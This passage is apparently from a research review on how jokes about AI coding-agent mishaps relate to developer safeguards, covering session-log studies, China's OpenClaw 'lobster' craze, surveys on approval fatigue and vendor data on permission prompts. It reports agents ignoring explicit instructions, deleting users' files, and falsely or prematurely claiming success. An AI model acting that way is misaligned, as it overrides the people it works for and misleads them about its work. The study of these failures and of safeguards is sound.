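The study included only episodes in which the developer corrected the agent, so the small number of disasters doesn't show that agents are safe when left alone. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution in the log, but in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues argue that developers are dealing with failures before they spread, and that this will be harder to sustain as agents work for longer without supervision. In command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate more, damage was already more likely to reach the wider project, or systems outside it, than in code editor sessions.

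Breaking an explicit instruction was the most common failure in both studies, even though they used different sources. It occurred in 38.3% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, close to the 40.4% that Al Hasan and Biswas found. The figures are this close partly by coincidence, because the teams used different definitions. But the same category ranking first in both studies is unlikely to be only an effect of how people file bug reports.

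### What the famous stories over- and under-represent

Several of the famous cases also began when an agent disobeyed an instruction. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Yue had asked for confirmation, and Craig had told the agent to leave the original files alone. The stories are representative of agent failures in that respect, although most disobeyed instructions cause nothing worse than irritation. Jokes about the apology tend to leave out the practical lesson, which is that an agent may not follow an instruction given in conversation, whereas a permission or a sandbox can enforce a limit.

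The six cases heavily over-represent permanent or near-permanent loss. All of them involve such loss, at least until someone found a copy, while only about 8.5% of the episodes from ordinary sessions involve damage of any kind. Someone who learned about agents only from such stories might therefore overrate the chance of a disaster in any one session. Critics of comic framing worry about the opposite error, and the same person could still underrate their own chance of a disaster.

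The agents in these stories are also unusually frank. "Sorry, typo" and the message to Craig are funny because the agent admits its mistake at once. In ordinary sessions, false or premature reports of success are common. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of episodes, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 even as the overall rate of misalignment fell. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 issues in which an agent claimed without evidence to have done something. A developer who has laughed at several quick confessions might come to expect one and not look for failures the agent hasn't mentioned. No study has tested this, but an experiment on jokes about agents could easily include it.

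Slow, quiet failures seldom become stories. In one of the GitHub issues, a developer had asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database and duplicated other services. Nothing broke, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Leaked passwords and keys, which appeared in 44 of the 547 issues, also offer no dramatic moment or apology to quote, and the harm may come long after the session has ended.

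A single anecdote hides how often failures recur. Tang and colleagues found that when one session in a repository contained misalignment, the next session did too 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. This may be because some projects are harder than others, but developers who treat each failure as an isolated oddity will miss whatever the sessions have in common.

The same mistake also happens to people who have never met. The "Sorry, typo" agent took a developer's own folder for a temporary backup. The same month, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had deleted a 700 GB home directory after a "fatal variable collision", meaning that two uses of the same name in a script conflicted. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 was unexpectedly deleting files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained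 that the model would try to create a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the setting that holds the user's home folder location, and then delete the real home folder by mistake.

These cases involve models from two companies, so switching to a rival is less likely to solve the problem. Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake", a phrase that would fit into a joke about a well-meaning assistant. But he also said it happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. Anyone who had laughed at the earlier deletions could compare those conditions with their own settings.

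## A national case: "raising a lobster" in China, 2026

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that deleted part of Summer Yue's inbox, became a craze in China in March 2026. Users there nicknamed it "the lobster" after its red logo and called installing and running it "raising a lobster". Unlike "Replie", Lemkin's own pet name for an agent, the nickname spread to newspapers, cloud companies and government ministries. Many users were not software practitioners, and the affection came before any mishap, so the case is more relevant to pet-like framing than to jokes about deletions.

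### What the phrases mean

The lobster predates the Chinese phrase. According to Sinica Podcast, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first named his project Clawd to echo Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic objected over its trademark, so he renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw, keeping the cartoon lobster as the logo. The verb in the Chinese phrase, *yǎng*, is the ordinary word for raising children, keeping pets or nurturing habits.

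A Guiyang newspaper extended the comparison on March 11 in *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026). According to the title, some people who had paid 500 yuan to install a "lobster" had already paid 199 yuan to remove it. The table combines vocabulary from this article and Sinica Podcast.

| Phrase | Literal meaning | What it refers to | Duty it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 养龙虾 | Raise a lobster | Running OpenClaw and improving it over time | Regular attention |
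| 领养 | Adopt | Getting it installed | Taking responsibility for it |
| 喂饲料 | Give it feed | Paying for tokens, the units of text an AI model processes | Meeting the running costs |
| 调教 | Train | Teaching it skills and rules | Correcting its behaviour |
| 托管站 | Boarding station | A cloud company's hosted version | Very little, since the company looks after it |

These are duties of care, not containment. An owner can feed and train an agent diligently without restricting which folders it can delete. The Guiyang article promised that a lobster would become more and more obedient if its owner fed it and taught it some rules. Yet the most common failure in both the bug reports and the session logs from ordinary coding work was ignoring an explicit instruction.

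The article also likened the version that runs on a user's own computer to keeping a crayfish in the kitchen, and called it safe because the data stay on the machine. That is a fair point about privacy, but an agent on the owner's computer is also best placed to delete the owner's files.

The entrepreneur Fu Sheng, who showed off his lobster to 550,000 livestream viewers, said in Xinmin Weekly (2026) that anyone who can talk can raise a lobster, but that whether they talk to it well is their problem and not the lobster's. His remark blames the owner before anything has gone wrong, much as "FAFO" does afterwards. Alongside his remarks, the magazine reported a ministry expert's warning that OpenClaw combined high system privileges with weak default security settings.

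### Promotion and warnings in the same weeks

Official warnings began before the craze peaked. The first alert from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology came on February 5, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). The ministry had found some installations with default or improper settings highly vulnerable to attacks and leaks. In early March, an account affiliated with the state secrets administration urged government agencies to be extremely cautious.

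On March 6 nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers installed OpenClaw on their laptops for free. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes students, retirees and office workers in the queue. Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu also adopted OpenClaw or products based on it. Private engineers charged 500 yuan, about $72, to install it at a customer's home or office, and some charged again to remove it.

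Shenzhen's Longgang district drafted awards of up to 2 million yuan for developers who contributed important code, and Gordon reports grants there of up to 10 million yuan for single-owner companies. The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industrial uses.

National bodies were meanwhile telling people to be careful:

- On March 8 the state news agency Xinhua published an introduction to OpenClaw with a risk warning attached.
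- On March 10 the national cyber emergency team called its default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, reported.
- On March 11 the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarised.
- On March 17 the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual. According to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), it covered excessive permissions and malicious plugins.
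- On March 22 the emergency team and a cybersecurity association released joint guidance. Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026) reported their advice that ordinary users install OpenClaw on dedicated devices or virtual machines, which are simulated computers separated from the real one.

Gordon cites a Bloomberg report of March 11 that government agencies and state-owned enterprises had been warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices. The industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies did not respond to written questions, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). It is therefore unclear how many organisations the restrictions covered, or whether they amounted to a ban.

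### Warnings about "lobsters"

Officials and state media used the nickname too. DIGITIMES's *China reins in OpenClaw surge, flags AI agent security risks* calls the state security ministry's manual "lobster security guidelines". China Daily's *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026) puns on the advice, and Qi's *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026) opens by asking readers whether they have "raised lobsters".

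The industry ministry's "six dos and six don'ts" went furthest. The Chinese text carried by Huanqiu uses the name OpenClaw in its title and then mostly "lobster", without joking, even in sentences about network segments and audit logs. The ministry advises developers to keep the lobster out of live systems, run it in a virtual machine or sandbox, grant it only the permissions a task needs, block high-risk commands and never run it from an administrator account. It advises users to require a second confirmation before the lobster deletes files and to back up their data before upgrading.

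Unlike "Sorry, typo", the text names specific things to check and change, which most comic accounts of mishaps leave out. It therefore supports the view that pet-like language and practical safeguards can go together. It is unclear whether the nickname helped the advice spread, but people who had paid a stranger to install "the lobster" might not have recognised a warning about OpenClaw. Cautious advice could attract attention. Global Times reported that on March 8 one of the trending topics on the social network Weibo was a suggestion from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that average users wait before installing OpenClaw.

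But no known study compares how many people read or followed warnings with and without the nickname. Comparing the February alert with the March ones would not isolate the nickname's effect, because by March far more people had a reason to read any warning about OpenClaw. Officials' use of an affectionate name could also have made the software seem approved.

### How many installations were exposed

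An exposed installation is one that strangers can reach over the internet, whether or not anyone has broken in. Exposure makes an attack possible, but a mishap can happen without an attacker. The counts of exposed installations are still useful because they measure how people set up their agents, while most of the evidence on the craze records only what people said.

| Date | Count | Who counted |
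|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Over 135,000 installations worldwide | SecurityScorecard, a US cybersecurity company |
| March 2026 | Over 340,000 installations worldwide | Public security monitoring data |
| March 2026 | Nearly 23,000 users in China | National Cybersecurity Alert Center |

The first figure appears in a Chinese college's risk notice, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*. The second appears in a university's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, which doesn't name the monitoring organisation. The third comes from *In China, a rush to 'raise lobsters' quickly leads to second thoughts*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News report.

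The Chinese figure is only about 7% of the larger worldwide one. That is hard to reconcile with SecurityScorecard's estimate, in the same NBC report, that China had almost twice as much OpenClaw usage as the United States. It is more likely that the counts measure different things, since one is of users and the other of installations, than that Chinese users were unusually well protected. The counts also don't show what share of installations was exposed. In China, 23,000 exposed installations would be almost a quarter of a total of 100,000, but about 2% of a million.

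The university notice also cites a default setting as a cause. Older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from other machines, not just from the computer they were running on. An owner who never changed that setting could be exposed whether they thought of the agent as a pet, an employee or a program.

There is no known later count of how many owners secured their installations. Some removed them, but others may have stopped using their agent without shutting it down, leaving it exposed and unmonitored.

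### Careless owners or attentive ones

The pet image conveys neither the access OpenClaw needs nor the danger this creates, and it may have attracted people who did not understand what they were allowing. In The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026), Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, says that the features that make OpenClaw useful also make it potentially dangerous, because it needs broad access to a computer to control it. The Wire China also reports that a backlash from so-called "lobster victims" prompted regulators to act, so some users learned about the risks from bad experiences.

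On the opposite reading, raising something takes continuing attention, and Sinica Podcast counts monitoring among the things the phrase implies. But *突然爆火的AI“龙虾* (2026), an article in a Fujian newspaper, told readers that they could set the rules and go to sleep while the lobster judged, decided and acted by itself. The Guiyang article called the same agent a tireless employee living in the computer. People who heard both descriptions could take "raising" to mean either close supervision or a short period of training before leaving the agent alone.

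The NBC report describes two users who don't quite fit either reading. Sky Lei, a creator in Beijing, felt that his agent was somewhat alive and was reluctant to "kill" it, but he removed it after three days because he thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Hu Qiyun, who was looking for software engineering jobs, admitted that he didn't know how the agent controlled his computer. He uninstalled it after a few days, then reinstalled it because its developers were updating it so quickly. He was relying on their fixes rather than on any safeguard of his own. Two interviews are too few to show which reaction was typical.

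The closest survey is *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026), which analysed answers from 436 people who had used OpenClaw. About 37% were industry professionals, and most of the rest were students. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.18 for perceived risk, just above the midpoint, 2.94 for distrust, and 3.90 for intention to keep using it. Seeing some risk and planning to continue doesn't make these users careless, because someone who runs the agent on a spare computer could give the same answers. Du didn't ask about the lobster image or permission settings.

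English-language research doesn't answer the question either. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studies how people delegate tasks, drawing on 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026 that mention OpenClaw by its current or earlier names. Reddit posts offer little evidence of how Chinese users talked on Weibo or Douyin. As of early December 2026, no known content analysis examines the Chinese phrases.

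An experiment would be fairly simple to set up. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students completed five tasks with OpenClaw on a study computer that held realistic but invented documents. Researchers could reuse this setup, tell half the participants that they were raising a lobster and the other half that they were configuring software with access to files, and compare which folders each group let OpenClaw access.

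### Why the timing doesn't settle it

Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) states that users coined the phrase to promote the agent and that it helped spur adoption. Sinica Podcast reverses the order, with the phrase arriving as the craze moved from the technology world into the mainstream. Both could be partly right, since a popular product acquires a nickname and a good nickname then brings in more people. But if the phrase was largely a product of the surge, their appearing together is weak evidence of the phrase's effect.

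Too much else happened in the same few weeks to isolate the effect of the comic framing. OpenClaw was new and could do things that familiar chatbots could not. Cloud companies had a commercial reason to promote it, and local governments were offering grants. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026) attributed much of the hype to fear of missing out, and noted that installers had since moved on to removing the software and recovering lost files. Survey results cited by The Wire China suggest that Chinese consumers were already more optimistic about AI than people elsewhere and less concerned about its safety. That attitude alone could produce both rapid adoption and weak safeguards.

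Difficult set-up could also explain much of the poor security. Early versions required users to handle access keys and type commands, so many people paid someone else to install the agent. These users had not chosen their agent's settings and might not know how to change them. The university also warned in its notice that the installer might be a thief.

Other countries don't provide a clear comparison either. Fudan University describes hundreds of enthusiasts wearing lobster-themed accessories at a Manhattan event on March 4, so the image was popular outside China too, although without the same subsidies or free installations by large companies. The worldwide exposure figures show that people also left agents open to the internet in places where nobody talked about raising them, so the phrase can't have been necessary for that mistake, though it may have made it more common in China.

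The craze faded within months. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reported on September 1 that the United States now had more OpenClaw installations than China, and attributed the decline mainly to the difficulty of the software and the cost of tokens. Worldwide weekly downloads peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March, then fell back to their level before the boom, according to Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026).

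People kept using the phrase "raising a lobster" after enthusiasm for OpenClaw had faded. When OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 31 with simpler installation and reworked security and permissions, 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) presented it as an attempt to make lobsters easier to raise. An endearing name was evidently not enough to keep people using an expensive and awkward tool, but it may have helped attract them before they knew how much it would cost.

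## Surveys and usage records: what developers who know of incidents do

Evidence from the OpenClaw craze mostly covers how people talked about their agents and includes little on how they set them up. Developer surveys and vendors' usage records give a better view of behaviour, including how often people approve an agent's actions without looking closely. One survey also asked developers whether they knew of incidents involving agents, and those who did reported taking less care. Trivialisation could explain this result, but several other explanations fit it at least as well.

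### Who answered the survey of 203 developers

Over five weeks in August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues recruited people who already used coding agents. Some came through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and others through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Anyone who gave a valid response could receive $6.

Of the 583 submissions, the researchers kept about a third. They removed 122 for faults such as duplicate entries, failed attention checks and missing answers. They removed another 251, all from the social media group, for finishing in under 13 minutes when the questionnaire should have taken 20 to 30. Seven more failed a manual review, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", presumably pasted from a chatbot. The screening may have excluded some people who answered quickly but honestly.

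The 203 who remained lived in 25 countries, with 64% in the United States. Half used agents every day, and 38% worked on live production systems, where a mistaken deletion could affect customers.

The sample included only developers who were still using agents, so it left out anyone who heard about a deletion and reacted strongly enough to quit. If stories lead the most cautious developers to quit, those who know the stories and keep using agents will look less careful than the whole group would have if no one had quit.

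### Awareness of incidents and approval without close review

Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. The types included running destructive or privileged commands, reading files that contain secrets, and changing the configuration of live systems. Of the 203 respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet and other outside services (36%).

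Nearly three-quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or concerning practice, involving agents. Of these 147 people, 103 (70%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

An odds ratio expresses the size of this gap. The odds in each group are the number of people who often approved without close review divided by the number who did not:

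- Aware: 103 ÷ 44 ≈ 2.34
- Unaware: 20 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.77
- Odds ratio: 2.34 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 3.0

Wu and colleagues' own method gives an odds ratio of 3.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 6.38. Aware developers were about 1.6 times as likely to approve without looking (70% versus 43%), not three times as likely, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

The researchers then adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for where they had been recruited. The odds ratio fell slightly, to 2.76 (interval 1.32 to 5.78). If 43% of unaware developers often approve without close review, then about 68% of otherwise similar developers who are aware would do so, with a plausible range of roughly 50% to 82%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be modest or very large.

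"Aware" is a broad category here. One of the concerning practices was agents writing passwords or keys directly into code, so a developer could count as aware without having heard of a deletion. The survey also did not distinguish jokes from other accounts, so a developer who had laughed at "Sorry, typo" would have given the same answer as one who had read a security bulletin.

### Why aware developers might check less

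People who use agents heavily probably hear more about incidents and also face more permission prompts. The adjustment accounts for only part of this, because of two developers who both use an agent daily, one may see five prompts a day and the other 200. Suppose stories have no effect, and 90% of developers who face very many prompts often approve without looking, compared with 30% of everyone else. To match the observed rates of 70% in the aware group and 43% in the unaware group, about two-thirds of the aware group would have to face very many prompts, but only just over a fifth of the unaware group. A difference in the number of prompts could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if the two groups worked very differently.

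Approval fatigue would make that explanation more plausible, since an experienced developer may know all the stories and still approve the agent's prompts without checking them. A year before the survey, the stories may even have made this developer more careful for a few weeks.

Causation could also run the other way. Developers who approve actions carelessly are more likely to have an accident, and would then know of at least one incident. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first, because they surveyed people only once.

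Some developers may instead supervise their agents by watching the output and stepping in when needed, as 57% did in the survey. Wu and colleagues suggest that these developers may read approval requests less closely. Others may have decided that certain actions are harmless. The researchers treat approval without close review as a habit, which can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action.

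Only one explanation for the gap involves how the story is told. An account with a happy ending can make a danger seem smaller, as the research on near misses found, and an account that mocks the victim can persuade readers that they are too sensible to need protection. If this explained the gap, developers who knew of incidents from jokes should approve more carelessly than those who knew of them from technical reports, but nobody has compared the two groups.

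A tendency to agree with every question is a less likely cause of the gap. It would raise both reported awareness of incidents and reported careless approval, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues excluded the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types of action.

Heavy exposure combined with approval fatigue seems the best of these explanations, because there is separate evidence that attention falls as prompts accumulate. The survey makes it harder to believe that knowing about incidents is enough to make developers read prompts, but it doesn't show that the knowledge made anyone less careful.

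### Worry without extra safeguards

Respondents were not complacent about agents in general. Most were very or extremely concerned about excessive permissions (64%) and unsafe commands (62%). Many also said they used safeguards:

| Safeguard | Share of the 203 respondents |
|---|---|
| Approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
| Restrictions on what the agent can access | 53% |
| Extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
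| Logs or audits of the agent's actions | 20% |

The most popular safeguard depends on people reading the prompts, which most respondents often failed to do for at least one type of action.

Wu and colleagues tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard and found no reliable link in any. Because they corrected for so many comparisons, a sample of this size could have missed weak links. Concern was associated with some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent a task, but in only 11 of 72 pairings. Removing such details takes a few seconds, while restricting an agent's access takes more work and may break something.

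This result fits poorly with both the prediction that jokes trivialise the danger and the prediction that developers learn from them. If concern and safeguards are only weakly related, making developers more or less worried may do little to change the safeguards they use. Wu and colleagues' published analysis relates safeguards to concern but not to awareness of incidents, so people who know the stories may still restrict their agents' access more often, even though they read fewer prompts.

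Effort probably deters some developers from using a sandbox. In a small survey for *SideKernel* (2026), a paper that presents a sandbox for Apple computers, 35 users of coding agents had never used one. Nine of them said the security benefit didn't seem worth the effort for what they did, and seven thought their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. The nine may have underrated the risk, or they may have been right that they had little to lose.

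General carefulness doesn't seem to explain who reads prompts either. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers with the specific habit of inspecting diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review, though the habit may not be the cause. A story that teaches a habit like this may be more useful than one that raises general alarm.

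### What practitioners say about permission prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the findings to design a survey. It drew 115 responses from industry contacts, social media and Reddit, and 107 respondents answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
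| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

Respondents could agree with several statements, so the shares do not add up to 100%. Self-reports can also vary with the wording of a statement. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

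Two of the interviewees describe opposite effects. One said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. This is the most direct testimony in these studies that stories about agents can change a practitioner's behaviour, and it supports the view that people learn from them. But the phrase suggests that the stories were frightening, and Salerno and colleagues don't indicate that they were funny. The same person had also once seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, and another time had refused several requests only for the agent to carry on another way, so it is hard to say how much of their caution came from stories.

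The other interviewee started out quite concerned about permissions, but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. The change came from repetition rather than joking. Others blamed deadlines. One said they had three hours to deliver something, so they let the agent generate it without reading anything and shipped the result once it worked in a test.

Three interviewees paid less attention to approval prompts when a sandbox or similar environment contained the agent. Relying more on the sandbox can be sensible. A developer who reads about an agent deleting a home folder, moves their own agent into a sandbox and then stops reading prompts has responded well to the story, but would look careless in a survey that asked only about approval.

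People also don't necessarily set firm limits when given the chance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them as a prompt. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. A frightening story could therefore lead someone to tighten their settings but still depend on approval prompts, the step at which attention fails.

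### What usage records add

Vendors can see what people do, so their data don't depend on self-reports. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post on the company's automated reviewer, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

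A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans doesn't prove this either, because people often reject a plan in order to improve it, while a request to list some files leaves little to improve.

Anthropic also reported a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

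The testers had reason to be less careful than working developers, because their test environment held none of their own files and a bad command would not have harmed them. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is strong evidence of approval fatigue, because the stakes were equally low throughout. The testers' behavior also differs greatly from what people report about themselves. Three-quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked risky requests more carefully, but six out of seven testers approved an obviously dangerous one.

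A joke would have to be very influential to visibly change how people handle prompts. If attention collapses within a single session, a story that someone read last month is unlikely to raise it much and can't lower it much further.

Jokes can more easily influence which settings developers choose, because they make that choice only occasionally. Many people turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either used the mode that skips these prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts skipped.

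Experience also changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

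Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is reasonable for ordinary coding mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interpretation is less reassuring for deletions, because a destructive command can finish before anyone reacts, as the script did in the September 2026 case.

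People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who try an agent a few times and leave. Developers who lost files early may have quit, which would leave veterans who were unusually lucky and are relaxed about approval. Anthropic's records cover what these users did, but not which stories they had read.

### How people respond to failures of their own

Most developers encounter far more errors in their own work than in stories, and the ones they encounter firsthand may matter more. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Even serious errors barely changed how participants used AI if they felt it had made them more capable.

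One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her far more in other parts of her life, including leaving a religious cult.

Another participant, a medical student, found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice. When he angrily asked how it would avoid doing this again, it replied with a fire emoji. He laughed about the mistake when he told the researchers why it hadn't made him more cautious. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said, and added that he had never trusted it.

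This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing someone laugh at an AI error and carry on as before. But the laughter doesn't seem to have caused his lack of caution. He said he already expected errors, which explains why he found the mistake funny and learned nothing new from it. A developer who jokes about an agent's latest blunder may likewise have a low opinion of the agent, with or without a good backup.

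The participants were not developers, and a chatbot that gives bad advice can't delete anyone's files. Beacock and colleagues also chose people who used AI in daily life, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped using it after an error. Their main finding still seems relevant, because developers report large benefits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. Developers will weigh stories about deletions against these benefits, so the stories are more likely to change what developers do if they include a way to keep the benefits, such as a sandbox, than if they only give reasons to distrust the agent.

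Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users, 45% of whom worked in software engineering, each rate five kinds of agent failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate to an agent again.

Survivorship bias probably explains some of this, since anyone who gave up agents permanently after a failure would be unlikely to join a study of frequent users. The failures people had experienced may also have been milder than the ones others imagined. Mittal and colleagues connect the result to a known pattern in research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

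That pattern conflicts with the worry about comic framing. Most developers know about deleted databases only from other people's descriptions, so they may take the danger more seriously than they would after a few minor failures of their own. However, the participants read a plain description of each kind of failure and then a scenario of about 150 words illustrating it. Nobody knows whether a joking description has the same effect.

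People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested rewriting their instructions or checking the work by hand. Mittal and colleagues describe the experienced users as more pragmatic, but changing permissions may be the better remedy for destructive actions. Agents often ignore explicit instructions, so better wording is a weak defence against an agent that can delete live data. Reading about a mishap might prompt some people to restrict permissions because they haven't yet found an easier way to cope.

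### What a survey would have to ask

A survey could detect an effect of framing only if it measured which framing people had seen. Asking them to list the stories they remember would work badly, since only half of Mittal and colleagues' participants could describe a specific failure of their own without help. Researchers could instead show people real headlines and posts about a deletion and ask which they had seen. They should include an invented one to find out how many people claim to recognise something they can't have seen.

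For each story that someone recognised, the researchers would need to ask whether it was presented as a joke, a warning or a technical report, and whether the person had read any practical advice in the replies. They would also need to ask how serious the person thought the event was and who or what they blamed for it.

The questions about behaviour should be specific enough to check: whether the sandbox is on, which approval mode the agent starts in, and when the person last restored a file from a backup. Researchers would also need dates, because a sandbox that someone set up before hearing a story can't be a result of it. Counting prompts per day would help separate the effect of stories from that of heavy use. The sample should also include people who have stopped using agents.

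Even a well-designed questionnaire would need many more people than these studies had. Suppose Wu and colleagues had asked the 147 respondents who knew of an incident how they first heard of one, and half had said through a joke. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about 15 percentage points either way, large enough to hide any effect of a realistic size.

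People who enjoy jokes about agents may also differ from those who read incident reports, so the strongest design would assign the stories at random. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) offer a partial model in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They randomly assigned 960 adults in the United States to scenarios based on reported AI incidents, and called the chatbot by an invented name, Waso, to keep opinions of a real product from affecting the answers. Participants readily recognised failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often missed those that come from how companies design and release a system. Developers know more than the general public, but if they miss the same kinds of failure, they would notice the agent's silly apology in a story about a deletion and overlook the default setting.

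Li and colleagues varied what went wrong, whereas a study of framing would keep the deletion the same and vary how the story was told. One group would read a joke, another a dry account of the same facts, and a third nothing about agents. Comparing the joke group with the third group, which the zombie experiment lacked, would show whether the joke did any harm.

If 20% of those who read the dry account added a safeguard and 10% of those who read the joke did, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 15% of those who read the joke added one, the researchers would need about 900 in each group, or 2,700 developers in all. With the participants' consent, the researchers could compare each person's agent settings before the story and a month later instead of relying on what people say they did.

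## The documentary record: how sandboxes and permission controls spread

Every new user of an agent starts with the settings its vendor chose, while jokes and warnings reach only some developers. Between July 2025 and October 2026, several makers of coding agents and hosting services made it harder for an agent to destroy data, or easier to recover it. Their release notes and blog posts record when they made each change and usually why. Replit and Railway publicly linked changes to a famous mishap. Anthropic and Cursor mostly wrote about users who had stopped reading prompts and letting agents work for longer.

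The reasons companies publish are imperfect evidence of their motives. A company in a scandal gains from presenting a feature it had already planned as a swift response, and one that sells autonomous agents gains from describing fewer interruptions as a safety measure.

### What each safeguard limits

| Safeguard | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and live data | An agent building an app changes a test database, not the one customers use | The agent can still ruin the test data |
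| Restricted file and network access (a sandbox) | Commands can change only certain folders and reach only certain servers | The agent can delete work inside the permitted folder |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted data stays recoverable for a set time | Nobody may notice before the time runs out |
| Backups held elsewhere | A command that destroys the original can't reach the copy | Work done since the last copy is lost |
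| Automated review | A second model blocks actions that look dangerous or that the user didn't ask for | The reviewer misses some of them |

Delayed deletion resembles a backup, because it makes a harmful deletion recoverable. The other three measures make one less likely.

### Changes from July 2025 to August 2026

| Date | Change | Reason given | Famous mishap cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
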